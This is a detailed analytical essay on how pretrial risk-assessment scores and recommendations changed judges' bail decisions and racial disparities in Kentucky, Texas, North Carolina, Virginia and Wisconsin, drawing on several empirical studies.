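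Comparing people by label is also a problem because "moderate" covered scores from 6 to 13. Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4 against 5.3), largely because more of them had missed court before or had felony or violent convictions. If the Black defendants within the moderate group also had longer records, judges would have heard about those records on the phone and may have been reacting to them.

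A later draft of Albright's study, from 2024, avoids this problem by comparing defendants with exactly the same number of points. It covers about 119,000 cases with white defendants and 23,000 with Black defendants. Before the law, judges granted release without money to 31% of white and 30% of Black defendants at low or moderate risk. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it, and the gap appeared at every score low enough for the recommendation. High-risk defendants showed no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

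Compared with the high-risk group, the law raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, because a larger share of them were rated high-risk. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so about two-thirds of it came from judges' departures.

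These figures still don't show that any judge treated Black and white defendants differently. For example, before the law, two judges might each have released 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants without requiring money. Judge A might then have raised the rate to 50% for both groups, while Judge B ignored the law.

| | White defendants | Released without money | Black defendants | Released without money |
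|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Judge B | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Both | 100 | 46 | 100 | 34 |

The law has created a 12-point gap between the two groups where there was none, although each judge treats both groups identically. An audit of either judge's decisions would find no racial bias.

Kentucky looks more like this example than like Stevenson's description of a judge who interprets the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. In more than half of the state's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful more than 30% were. When Albright repeated the analysis and let each judge respond differently to the law, the racial difference in the law's effect fell from 8.0 points to 1.7 and was no longer statistically significant. Letting the response vary by county instead reduced the difference to 2.4 points.

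Stevenson had reached a similar result in 2018 for actual release from jail. After the law, leniency increased more among judges who saw more white defendants, which widened the racial gap statewide. Once she allowed each circuit court its own trend over time, she found no remaining change in racial disparities.

Individual judges could still have treated Black defendants differently. Albright's estimate of 1.7 points has a wide margin of error, and the data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 9 points for Black defendants before the same judge to an advantage of about 5. Judges made these decisions by telephone without seeing the defendant, but a name and a county often suggest a person's race, and the forms available to judges at the time listed it. (Kentucky has since removed it.) Equal changes after the law also wouldn't rule out unfairness in how judges had set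 bail all along. The 2025 version of the study no longer has a section on race, so the 2024 draft is the fullest account of these results.

On average, judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. The reason is an open question. Albright suggests that these judges may have felt less protected by the recommendation if a release went wrong, because lenient reforms attract more public scrutiny in racially mixed places. This explanation fits the pattern, but Albright had no direct measure of what the judges feared.

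Albright tested other explanations for the 94 judges with enough information. The pattern changed little when Albright accounted for the judge's race, sex and experience, a contested election in 2010, or the earlier rearrest rate among the judge's defendants. County size was harder to rule out. Kentucky's Black population is concentrated in its cities, and when Albright added county population and whether the county was rural, the link with the share of Black defendants weakened and was no longer statistically significant. Urban judges may have responded less for reasons unrelated to race, such as more serious caseloads or closer press coverage, and Black defendants would then have gained less because of where they lived.

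## The effect of a recommendation apart from the score in Kentucky

Most courts introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, so either could cause a change in judges' decisions. In Kentucky, judges could hear a defendant's risk level both before and after June 2011, and only the recommendation was new. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, could therefore conclude that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

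Her study covers the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases. The court's data contained only the risk level that judges heard, so she recalculated each defendant's points from the checklist items. The advice covered the roughly 90% of cases that scored below 14. Judges had been granting release without requiring money in only 32% of cases, so many decisions could change.

### Two ways to measure the change

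The first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among defendants who got the new advice with the change among those who didn't. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants, a relative increase of about half. (The study's table of results lists 16 points and 142,466 cases, both slightly higher than the figures in its text.) Judges therefore relied substantially on the advice, although they still rejected it in more than half of the cases it covered.

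The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the advice. Judges are unlikely to have taken the lack of advice in high-risk cases as a hint to be strict, because the rate for high-risk defendants hardly moved. If they had, the gap between the groups would have widened without any extra leniency for anyone.

The rate rose at every score that qualified for the advice. It rose from 60% to about 75% among defendants who scored 0, and from 18% to about 28% among those who scored 13.

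However, high-risk defendants are a small and unusual comparison group, and other parts of the 2011 law may have affected them differently. For example, the law had a separate release rule for drug charges, and judges could probably justify an exception to it more easily if the defendant had a long record. The drug rule could then have increased release more among low- and moderate-risk defendants, even if every judge ignored the new advice.

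Albright's second method, difference-in-discontinuities, reduces this problem by focusing on defendants close to the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have similar records, but after June 2011 judges were advised to release only those with 13. She fitted a trend across the scores on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two trends at that point. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be granted release without money bail than those just above it, whose rate was 16%.

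The recommendation can't explain all of that gap, because two other things also change at the cut-off. Judges heard "moderate" for defendants just below it and "high" for those just above it. About 40% of defendants just below the cut-off had a prior felony conviction, compared with about 60% just above it. Both differences also existed before the law, when there were no recommendations, and the gap then was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of nearly 40% on the base of 16%.

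### Judges who had not been hearing the risk level

This subtraction works only if judges used the risk levels as much before the law as after it. They may not have, because considering the levels was optional until the law took effect.

Suppose that hearing "moderate" instead of "high" makes a judge 8 percentage points more likely to release someone without money, and that the advice has no effect. If judges heard the level in only half of cases before the law took effect and in every case afterward, the gap at the cut-off would grow from 4 points to 8. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one would then wrongly attribute to the advice a 4-point increase that came entirely from the labels.

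The records don't show what the pretrial officer and the judge discussed, so Albright relied on the other cut-off, between 5 points (low risk) and 6 points (moderate risk), to estimate how often judges had used the levels. The level changes there too, but she treats the advice as the same on both sides, since the law recommended release without money for both.

| Cut-off | What changes there | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
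|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | Label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | Label, felony records and, after the law, advice | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The gap between low and moderate risk was 80% as large before the law as after it (7.9 divided by 9.9). If every judge had used the levels all along, the gap should have been the same in both periods, so this suggests that judges used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. The estimate assumes that judges who had ignored the levels responded like other judges once they had to consider them, and that judges had used the levels equally often at both cut-offs.

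She then worked out how much the other 20% of cases could have inflated the result. The 6.5-point gap before the law combines 80% of the labels' full effect with the effect of the felony convictions. If the convictions had no effect, the labels' full effect would be 6.5 divided by 0.8, or 8.1 points. The law would then have added 20% of that, or 1.6 points, just by making judges consider the level. Subtracting 1.6 from 6.2 gives an effect of 4.6 points for the recommendation. If instead the convictions explained the whole gap, the labels would have no effect and the recommendation would account for all 6.2 points. Its effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30–40% of the base rate of 16%.

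The lower figure depends heavily on the estimate that judges used the levels in 80% of cases before the law. If they had used them in two-thirds of cases, the lower limit would be about 3 points, and if they had used them in half, it would be about zero. But 80% may be too low, because the law required judges to consider extra conditions for moderate-risk defendants and not for low-risk ones, so the advice differed slightly across the lower cut-off. If this made judges more lenient toward the low-risk group, it widened the gap between the two groups after the law and made judges' earlier use of the levels look rarer than it was.

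Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk points, a group that makes up 7% of the cases. A judge who knows that such a person has no convictions, pending case or missed court dates learns almost nothing more from the words "low risk". Yet release without money rose in this group too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%. This is good evidence that the recommendation itself mattered because it doesn't rely on the 80% estimate, although it does rely on a comparison with high-risk defendants, who are very different from this group.

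### Less than three months of baseline

The two groups' rates moved in parallel during the 82 days of data from before the law, but that period is too short to rule out a difference that develops slowly or varies by season.

It also leaves few cases near the upper cut-off. Scores above 17 were rare, and only 22 defendants had a score of 18 before the law. Because scores are whole numbers, the trends are fitted to only a few points on either side of a cut-off, and the estimates of the earlier gaps are noisy. The range of 4.6 to 6.2 points leaves out this noise, because it treats the four estimated gaps as exact and varies only the unknown effect of the labels. The 2.0-point difference at the lower cut-off was not statistically significant, so the data can't rule out that judges used the levels in every case before the law, or that they used them in fewer than 80%.

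Albright's headline figure has fallen as she has revised the study. The March 2024 version reported a 50% increase for marginal cases, based on gaps of 13.7 points after the law and 6.1 before. Adjusting for judges who had not used the levels reduced the difference between these gaps from 7.6 points to 6.2, but the 50% figure was based on the unadjusted difference. The November 2024 version reported 40%, and the April 2025 version reported 30–40%. Neither gap changed by more than about a point between the first version and the last, but these changes reduced the difference between the gaps by almost a fifth.

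Albright cites two studies of other decisions that also suggest recommendations have effects of their own. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that recommendations from criminal sentencing guidelines affected sentences even when calculation mistakes made them too high or too low. Hausman (2024) found that the release rate in US immigration detention fell by half after the risk assessment stopped recommending release. But the assessment's predictions changed at the same time, so that case, unlike Kentucky's, can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the predictions.

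### Blame for a visible mistake

Albright compares two theories of why judges would respond to a recommendation that follows automatically from a risk level they already know. In the first, the recommendation affects judges only by informing their predictions about the defendant. In the second, it makes a release that goes wrong less damaging to the judge.

In her model, judges weigh only the damage to their own reputations. If a judge requires no money, the defendant may miss court or commit a new offense, and people then blame the judge. If the judge requires money, the defendant may stay in jail because they can't pay, which also does some damage to the judge's reputation. If the defendant pays and then misses court or commits an offense, the judge's reputation does not suffer, because the strict decision looks justified.

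Let *p* be the chance of misconduct if the defendant is free without money bail, and *m* the cost of that misconduct to the judge. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *d* the cost of that detention to the judge. The judge requires money if

*q* × *d* < *p* × *m*, which is the same as *d* / *m* < *p* / *q*.

Under the first theory, the new advice can change only *p*. Kentucky's judges already knew the risk level, and the advice gave them no new information about the defendant, so *p* and their decisions should stay the same. Under the second theory, advice to release lowers *m*, because the judge can point to the legislature if something goes wrong. This raises *d* / *m*, so fewer cases meet the condition for money bail.

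For example, suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping someone in jail, and misconduct is four times as bad for the judge as detention. The judge will require money from anyone with more than a 12.5% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation makes misconduct half as bad for the judge, that threshold doubles to 25%. A defendant with a 20% chance would have faced money bail before the law but not after it, even though the judge's estimate of his risk is the same.

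The theory relies on the fact that only lenient mistakes are visible. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who was arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before trial. Nobody can prove how he would have behaved at home, so if the bail was a mistake, the judge will never have to answer for it. A judge who had released him would have had to answer for anything White did in those 83 days.

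The same reasoning suggests that ignoring advice to be strict should leave a judge more exposed to blame. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Kentucky's law can't test this half of the theory because it never recommended money bail or detention.

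### Other reasons to follow the advice

The results fit the second theory, but the study has no direct measure of blame, and several other explanations would produce the same pattern.

One possibility is that judges did learn something about risk from the advice. By Albright's own account, the levels were only relative, so judges knew that a moderate-risk defendant was riskier than a low-risk one but not how likely either was to miss court. A judge who thought "moderate" meant a 30% chance of trouble might have lowered that guess on learning that the legislature wanted such people released. In the model, *p* would fall while *m* stayed the same. This explanation is less plausible for people charged with misdemeanors who had no record. Judges already knew they were low-risk, yet they benefited about as much as others.

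Judges may also have followed the advice because it was in a statute. The words "shall order" may have made some of them feel obliged to release low-risk defendants, without any thought for their reputations. As evidence for blame-shifting, Albright cites reports that New York City judges often said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. But a judge who really felt bound by the law would say the same thing.

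Judges also have to give a reason for departing from the default. It is easy to say "flight risk" to a pretrial officer, but it may be awkward when the defendant is accused of shoplifting and has a job, a local address and no record. A judge with a few minutes for each call might prefer to accept the default.

Judges may also have followed the recommendations because they felt obliged to follow the statute or disliked having to justify an override. The advice would still have affected them through something other than prediction, so the evidence for that broad conclusion is stronger than the evidence that blame was the reason. In an undated and apparently newer abstract, Albright keeps the 30–40% estimate but no longer mentions liability. She writes instead that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions" and work through preferences as well as predictions, which would cover any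 of these motives. Her December 2025 CV lists the study as under revision for an economics journal, but it was not among the forthcoming articles of *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in late 2026.

Elections offer a more direct test of whether judges fear blame. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The liability theory predicts this, because releasing someone against advice is riskiest for a judge when voters are paying attention. However, judges who just wanted to look tough before an election would also detain more high-risk people, whatever the advice.

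The liability theory also doesn't easily explain why the law's effect had faded by 2016, when judges could point to the statute as they could in 2011. Judges may have learned by then that this excuse didn't satisfy anyone, but there is no evidence of this.

### More lenient decisions and more accurate ones

Albright's study measures bail decisions, not what defendants did afterwards, so it can't show whether the additional releases were wise. A recommendation could improve decisions by helping judges choose the right people to release, or it could simply make them release more people. She contrasts bail, where judges have no fixed number of releases, with public housing for homeless people, where the number of homes is fixed and a risk assessment can change only who gets one.

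In Kentucky, the recommendation mainly changed how many defendants judges released without money bail. Defendants with no points and those with 13 received the same recommendation, and it raised the share released this way by a similar amount in both groups, from 60% to about 75% for those with no points and from 18% to about 28% for those with 13. Judges still favored people with low scores about as strongly as before. Near the upper cut-off, their decisions arguably became less closely tied to risk, because the gap in release rates between people with 13 and 14 points roughly doubled although their records remained very similar.

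Suppose a judge excuses 15 more defendants from money bail, none of whom could have paid it, and one in five of them will miss court or commit an offense. Twelve of the 15 would have been false positives if jailed, and the other three are now false negatives. The judge makes fewer mistakes in total, but she would have done equally well by choosing 15 people at random from those with the same risk. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how many weeks in jail are justified to prevent one missed hearing or one crime.

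*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) estimates that trade-off for a different Kentucky program, which automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses without bail. The program reduced the total hours they spent in jail by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

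## Evidence from rollouts in Texas, North Carolina and Virginia

Rollouts outside Kentucky also changed bail decisions, but how much the risk scores contributed is often unclear. Travis County, Texas, released slightly more people without money bail after it introduced scores in 2013, but the effect disappeared after about two months. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, cut its use of money bail sharply when it adopted the PSA in 2014, but most of the change came from officials who never saw the PSA. In Virginia, a randomized trial found higher release rates where pretrial officers used a new guideline for their recommendations, although judges still rejected most recommendations to release. Virginia is better known for using risk assessment in sentencing, which has different aims.

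### Two months of change in Travis County

On January 14, 2013, Travis County, which includes Austin, began scoring nearly all defendants with the pretrial tool of the Ohio Risk Assessment System. The score is based on a person's age, past missed court dates, earlier jail terms, job, housing and drug use. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and classed the person as low, moderate or high risk. The officer often also recommended release or detention, and sent recommendations for release to the judge.

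Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked just before that date with people booked just after it. They fitted a trend to the outcomes on each side of the date and measured the gap between the two trends on that day. Albright used a similar method in Kentucky, but with a cut-off in the score instead of a date. The method assumes nothing else relevant to bail changed that day. The county hadn't advertised the date, and the defendants on either side of it were alike in almost every way the records cover. The data contain 143,092 cases that ended between 2011 and 2015, but the estimates for bail and detention use only the 12,000 to 48,000 closest to the date.

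| Outcome | Average, all years | Change at the start date |
|---|---|---|
| Release without money bail | 63% | Up 2.9 to 4.7 points |
| More than two days in jail | 35% | Down 2.5 to 3.5 points |
| Nonviolent rearrest before trial | 10.6% | Up 1.0 to 1.3 points |
| Violent rearrest before trial | 1.5% | Down 0.1 to 0.4 points |

These changes are averages over everyone booked, including the roughly one in five who never got a score. If the policy affected only people with scores, its effect on them was about a quarter larger than these averages.

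In Kentucky, the number of people excused from money bail rose much more than the number released from jail. In Travis County, the two increases were nearly the same size, so most of the people newly excused from paying would probably otherwise have stayed in jail for at least a few days. That would make sense if the policy mainly helped people who couldn't pay. Release without money bail rose by 3 to 7 percentage points among defendants the county classed as indigent and by 1 to 3 points among the rest, although chance could explain the difference between the groups.

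The evidence on misconduct is weaker. Sloan and colleagues didn't estimate the effect on missed court dates, so the study can't show whether people without a deposit at stake were less likely to return. The rise in nonviolent rearrests is only sometimes distinguishable from chance, and only by a lenient standard. The researchers say they can rule out an increase of more than 2% in violent rearrests, but that holds only for their most precise estimate. Violent rearrests were so rare that the margins of error on the other five estimates allow increases of roughly 10% to 40%.

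The jump in mid-January is hard to credit to the scores alone, mainly because judges and pretrial staff received training at about the same time. The training, the scores, the new recommendations or all three together could have caused it. The county had also scored some people in a pilot in the preceding months, which would make the jump smaller if judges had already started to respond.

The jump is unlikely to be due to chance. Sloan and colleagues repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates on which the county introduced nothing new. Only about 2% of those dates showed a larger rise in release without money bail, and about 4% showed a larger fall in detention. But few of the dates fell in mid-January, so this check can't rule out some regular change in how the courts work after the holidays.

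The rate of release without money bail returned to its earlier level about two months after the start date. Pretrial services suggested that enthusiasm after the training had worn off. The county was still scoring most defendants, so judges apparently went back to deciding as they had before. This longer comparison is less reliable than the one around the start date, because other conditions could have changed in the meantime. But if it is right, the effect faded much faster than in Kentucky, where part of it lasted for years. One possible reason is that Kentucky's recommendation came from a statute.

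### Mecklenburg County's magistrates

Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, had used Virginia's pretrial tool since 2011 and replaced it with the PSA in June 2014. Around the same time, it trained court staff to use risk assessment and encouraged officials to release people without money bail unless they were high-risk. Soon afterwards, new leaders made further changes.

*Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) covers 93,950 cases that began with an arrest between 2012 and 2015. Like Stevenson in Kentucky, the researchers used an interrupted time series. They compared outcomes for people arrested in December 2014 with outcomes projected from the earlier trend. Officials required money bail from 40% of the people arrested that month, against a projected 51%.

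That 11-point drop is the effect of the whole reform. To find out how much of it came from the PSA, the researchers used the order in which officials see a case. An arrested person first goes before a magistrate, who sets the terms of release based on the charge, the criminal record and the arresting officer's report. Staff compute the PSA later, and only for people who go on to jail, in time for a hearing before a judge, usually on the next business day. The PSA report therefore can't explain any change in magistrates' decisions.

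The table shows how often people got release without payment or supervision.

| Stage and cases | PSA available | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistrate hearing, all cases | No | 18.0% | 29.8% |
| First appearance before a judge, domestic violence cases | Yes | 35.6% | 39.3% |
| Final decision, all cases | Only in cases that reached a judge | 36.9% | 46.6% |

The rise of almost 12 points at the magistrate hearing is large enough to account for the entire rise in final decisions. Training and the new emphasis on release probably changed magistrates' decisions, but the study can't separate their effects.

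It is harder to tell whether judges also changed their decisions, because magistrates were releasing more of the easy cases and leaving judges with a more difficult group. The same thing happened in Kentucky after police began issuing citations for minor offenses. Redcross and colleagues therefore looked at domestic violence cases. State law normally stops magistrates from releasing these defendants, so the change in magistrates' decisions couldn't affect which of them reached a judge. Judges released 4 percentage points more of them than projected and required money bail from 3 points fewer, which the researchers regard as little change.

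But domestic violence cases aren't a very good test of the PSA. The county's framework called for a stricter recommendation for anyone facing such a charge. A defendant with a low score might be recommended for release in a theft case but not in a domestic violence case, so judges had less reason to become lenient. The judges had also been receiving scores from Virginia's tool for three years. The result suggests that replacing one tool with another changed little in these cases, as in Kentucky in 2013, but it can't show what happens when judges get a score for the first time.

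In a supplementary report, Redcross and colleagues found that judges' decisions matched the PSA recommendation in 61.5% of cases, were more lenient in 24.2%, and were stricter in 14.3%. The researchers counted release with supervision and release without it as the same decision.

### Which defendants benefited in Mecklenburg County

The same report divides defendants by risk level. Because nobody had a PSA score before June 2014, the researchers calculated scores for everyone from court records. In each pair below, the first figure is the projected rate for December 2014 and the second is the actual rate.

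| Risk level | Money bail | Booked into jail | New charge before the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50%, 36% | 71%, 55% | 15%, 15% |
| Moderate | 55%, 49% | 83%, 70% | 29%, 32% |
| High | 51%, 48% | 81%, 73% | 40%, 45% |

If the old trend had continued, officials would have required money bail from about half of defendants at every risk level. After the reform, low-risk defendants were clearly less likely than others to face money bail. In Kentucky, by contrast, the 2011 recommendation raised release rates by similar amounts for people with very different scores. Mecklenburg's officials became better at distinguishing low-risk defendants from others, and much of this improvement probably happened without the PSA report. Magistrates could see the criminal record, which contains most of the information used in the score.

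Most of the jail stays avoided would have been short. The share of people booked into jail was 63%, compared with a projected 73%, but the share held for at least ten days was only about 2 points lower than projected, and the share held for at least thirty days was less than 1 point lower. So about eight in ten of the people who avoided jail would have been released within ten days.

MDRC says in its summary that the county released more people without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But new charges were about 4 points above the projection for moderate-risk defendants and 5 points above for high-risk defendants. Missed court dates were close to the projection at every risk level, and the largest difference was 1.4 points, among high-risk defendants.

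The additional releases probably didn't cause the rise in new charges. Most of the people who avoided jail spent only a few more days free, too little time for many new offenses. Some may have been less careful because they had no deposit to lose, but money bail fell least in the high-risk group, where new charges rose most. Redcross and colleagues suggest that crime or police practice had changed. If so, the same changes could have affected the results for bail and jail, which is the main weakness of the comparison. Monthly rates also varied so much before the reform that the researchers don't report whether any of the effects are statistically significant.

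### Virginia's guideline for bail recommendations

Virginia's pretrial officers already had a risk tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, but no rule for turning its result into a recommendation. The tool gives up to 9 points for eight items, such as a pending charge, a criminal record or a history of drug abuse, and sorts people into five risk levels. The state then developed the Praxis, a grid that combines the risk level with the type of charge. Each cell contains a supervision level and a recommendation for or against release without payment.

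The shoplifter from earlier would get 1 point for his pending case and 1 for his old conviction, assuming he had a settled home and job and no history of drug abuse, which would put him at below-average risk. For theft at this level, the grid recommended release without payment and a monthly meeting with a pretrial officer. One more point would put him at average risk, where the grid still recommended release for theft but not for a violent or firearm charge.

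*Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines* (Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance, 2015) reports a trial of the Praxis that randomly assigned Virginia's 29 pretrial agencies to four groups. One group received the Praxis and training in how to use it, another received training in supervision techniques, a third received both, and the fourth received neither. The full trial began in July 2013 and ran for a year. Officers in every group kept using the existing risk tool, so the trial, like Kentucky's 2011 law, added a rule for recommendations to a score that officials already had.

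| At the first appearance | Agencies without the Praxis | Agencies with the Praxis |
|---|---|---|
| Officer recommended release without payment | 23.9% | 37.6% |
| Judge granted it | 8.9% | 14.5% |

The first row covers 32,760 cases, and the second covers the 26,442 in which the researchers analyzed the judge's decision. Danner and colleagues report that judges released defendants 1.9 times more often in the Praxis groups. Rose (2018) repeats this figure in *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview*, a presentation for the state's criminal justice department. But 1.9 is an odds ratio, adjusted for risk, charge and demographics. It compares the number of people released for each person not released. The release rates in the table differ by a factor of about 1.6.

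Judges' decisions agreed with the officers' recommendations in 76.5% of cases, mostly ones in which both opposed release without payment. By the study's counts, officers recommended release without payment in 7,818 of the cases with a judge's decision, and judges refused it in 5,529 of them, or 71%. When officers recommended against it, judges granted it in 4% of cases.

Officers with Praxis training also departed from the grid's advice in 20% of cases, and were almost always stricter when they did. As a result, judges didn't receive a release recommendation for some defendants whom the grid recommended releasing.

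According to Danner and colleagues, judges were 8.8 times more likely to release someone when the officer recommended it. This figure is also an odds ratio, and it measures agreement between judges and officers, not whether judges relied on the recommendation. The comparison between randomly assigned agencies is better evidence that the Praxis changed decisions.

But even this comparison is less certain than one would expect from the large number of cases. The researchers randomized only 29 agencies, but their significance tests treat each defendant as an independent observation. If a large agency with unusually lenient judges was assigned to a Praxis group, it could raise the group's release rate for reasons unrelated to the grid, and the difference would still look highly significant. Comparing each court with its own release rate before the experiment would have reduced this problem, but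 the researchers adjusted only for the characteristics of the defendants and their charges.

Something other than the recommendations may have influenced judges' decisions. When officers gave the same advice in otherwise similar cases, the odds that a judge released the defendant were about 36% higher in the Praxis areas. The program also trained other people in the justice system in those areas, which may have made judges more willing to release defendants, or those courts may have been more lenient from the start.

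The study doesn't measure how many people the Praxis kept out of jail, since some would have paid a secured bond anyway. Its misconduct results cover only the 14,382 people under pretrial supervision, of whom about 4% missed court and about 5% were rearrested. The odds of each were about 20% lower in the Praxis groups, a difference of roughly one percentage point.

The researchers attribute this to the Praxis, but the grid also changed who received supervision and how much, so the result isn't evidence that judges released safer people. Trained staff used the grid's supervision level 84% of the time, while untrained staff happened to choose the same level in only about a third of cases. Better-chosen supervision could have reduced misconduct, or the supervised groups could have differed in ways the adjustments missed. The results exclude people released without supervision.

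In 2016 the state revised both the risk tool and the grid. The new version has six risk levels and different weights, so officers and judges may follow it more or less often than they followed the original.

### Virginia's low-risk offenders at sentencing

The better-known research on Virginia concerns people who have already been convicted. In 2002, at the legislature's request, the state's sentencing commission adopted a risk assessment for people convicted of nonviolent offenses. A probation officer typically fills in a short worksheet. Under the state's sentencing guidelines, offenders who score low enough qualify for an alternative to prison, but the judge doesn't have to grant one.

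*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2018) examined 8,443 offenders eligible for the assessment. The assessment rated 3,396 of them as low-risk, and 1,433 of these, or 42%, received an alternative sentence. For most of them the alternative was time in a local jail instead of a state prison, so judges who followed the advice often still jailed the person.

The 42% measures how often judges' decisions matched the recommendation, not how much the assessment influenced them, and judges varied greatly in how they used it. In a survey, a sizable minority of judges were very uncomfortable with using risk assessment at sentencing, and one who paid it little attention added, "I also don't go to psychics." Others welcomed it as a way to shorten sentences for low-risk people. Judges had received almost no training in how to use it, and prosecutors often left it out of plea negotiations.

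*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied how the assessments affected felony sentences. The 2019 version reported that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones, though they seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version finds no detectable reduction in incarceration or improvement in public safety.

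Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that recidivism fell, although shifting prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring offenders should reduce crime if the scores predict well, by keeping the people most likely to reoffend in prison longer. They attribute this at least partly to judges' discretion. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, in ways that suggest they had aims besides preventing new crimes.

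The clearest example is that judges treated young offenders more leniently than recommended. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, fewer people were incarcerated, but young offenders received longer sentences.

Suppose a 20-year-old man and a 45-year-old man with the same record commit the same theft. The younger man is more likely to reoffend, so the assessment favors prison for him and an alternative for the older man. A judge may do the opposite because courts have traditionally considered young people less to blame for what they do. This may lead to more crime, but that wouldn't show that she misjudged the risk. She may have known that the younger man was more likely to reoffend and still decided that he deserved the lighter sentence.

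### What sentencing can show about bail

Overrides at sentencing are hard to score as right or wrong because a sentencing judge may want to punish, deter other people or give someone a chance to reform, as well as prevent new crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that deterrence and retribution can affect a judge's decision even when the judge's estimate of the risk matches the algorithm's. A bail judge has fewer legitimate aims, and punishment isn't one of them because the defendant has not been convicted.

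The same leniency toward a young defendant therefore has a weaker justification at bail. A bail judge who disregards age is ignoring a real predictor of the outcome she is supposed to consider. She could still have a good reason, for example that a student would lose a college place after a few weeks in jail. But she can't justify leniency on the grounds that the defendant deserves less punishment. Virginia's sentencing results don't show whether bail judges often override the assessment in this way, or whether doing so leads to more missed hearings and arrests.

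Judges also reach the two decisions differently. Bail judges often have only a few minutes and little information, so they may rely on a score more than sentencing judges do. At sentencing, the prosecutor and the defense may already have agreed on a punishment, so an apparent override by the judge may result from a plea bargain.

The decline in use over time is more likely to be relevant to bail, because it appeared in bail decisions in Kentucky and Travis County as well as in Virginia's sentencing courts. Fear of voters can't be the whole explanation, because Virginia's judges are chosen by the legislature. Perhaps judges everywhere pay more attention to a tool while it is new. None of these studies tested that idea directly, and in each place the evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the initial change.

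Nearly everyone convicted of a nonviolent felony eventually leaves prison, so researchers who study sentencing can observe whether they reoffend, although time in prison may have changed them. The rollout studies still face the selective labels problem for defendants who stay in jail until trial, because researchers can't observe what those defendants would have done if released.

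## The Dane County trial that hid the score in half of cases

Courts usually introduce risk scores alongside training and other reforms, which makes it hard to tell what the scores changed. Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by giving its court commissioners the PSA printout in half of cases and withholding it in the other half. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of cases when they had the printout and in 70% when they didn't. The printout changed some decisions, but commissioners would have matched most of the recommendations without it.

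### Even and odd case numbers

Dane County, which includes Madison, has about 540,000 people. Its officials became interested in risk assessment partly because of racial disparities in the local justice system, and they asked the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School to test the PSA as the county introduced it. The researchers assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each one for two years.

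According to the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), a clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence. Staff printed the PSA sheet for the hearing if the number was even, and the software blocked printing if it was odd. Cheating would have been difficult because the court clerk usually read out the case number at the start of the hearing, so everyone in the room knew whether there should be a printout. The two groups were closely matched on race, sex, age, charges and PSA scores.

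Comparing the years before and after the county introduced the PSA would have been much less reliable. Around the same time, the county cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, started sending text reminders of court dates, and issued many citations in place of arrests. These changes affected both odd-numbered and even-numbered cases.

Commissioners handled 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, usually spending three to seven minutes on each. When there was a printout, they often asked the lawyers why their proposals differed from it, although the lawyers had typically received it only minutes earlier. Commissioners usually mentioned the printout when announcing their decisions, and if they forgot, the staff member who had prepared it often spoke up. This made the printout harder to overlook than a risk level that an officer reads out over the phone.

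One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of the cases, so the trial mostly measures how he responded to the PSA. Another commissioner might have responded much more strongly or not at all, since judges in Kentucky and New York differed greatly in how often they followed recommendations.

Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the FTA score and the missed court dates behind it, then at whether the person had another case pending, and then at the NCA score. Although he called the PSA "the best tool I have," he paid little attention to the violence flag, and he gave the recommendation less weight because he doubted that the local rules behind it were based on evidence.

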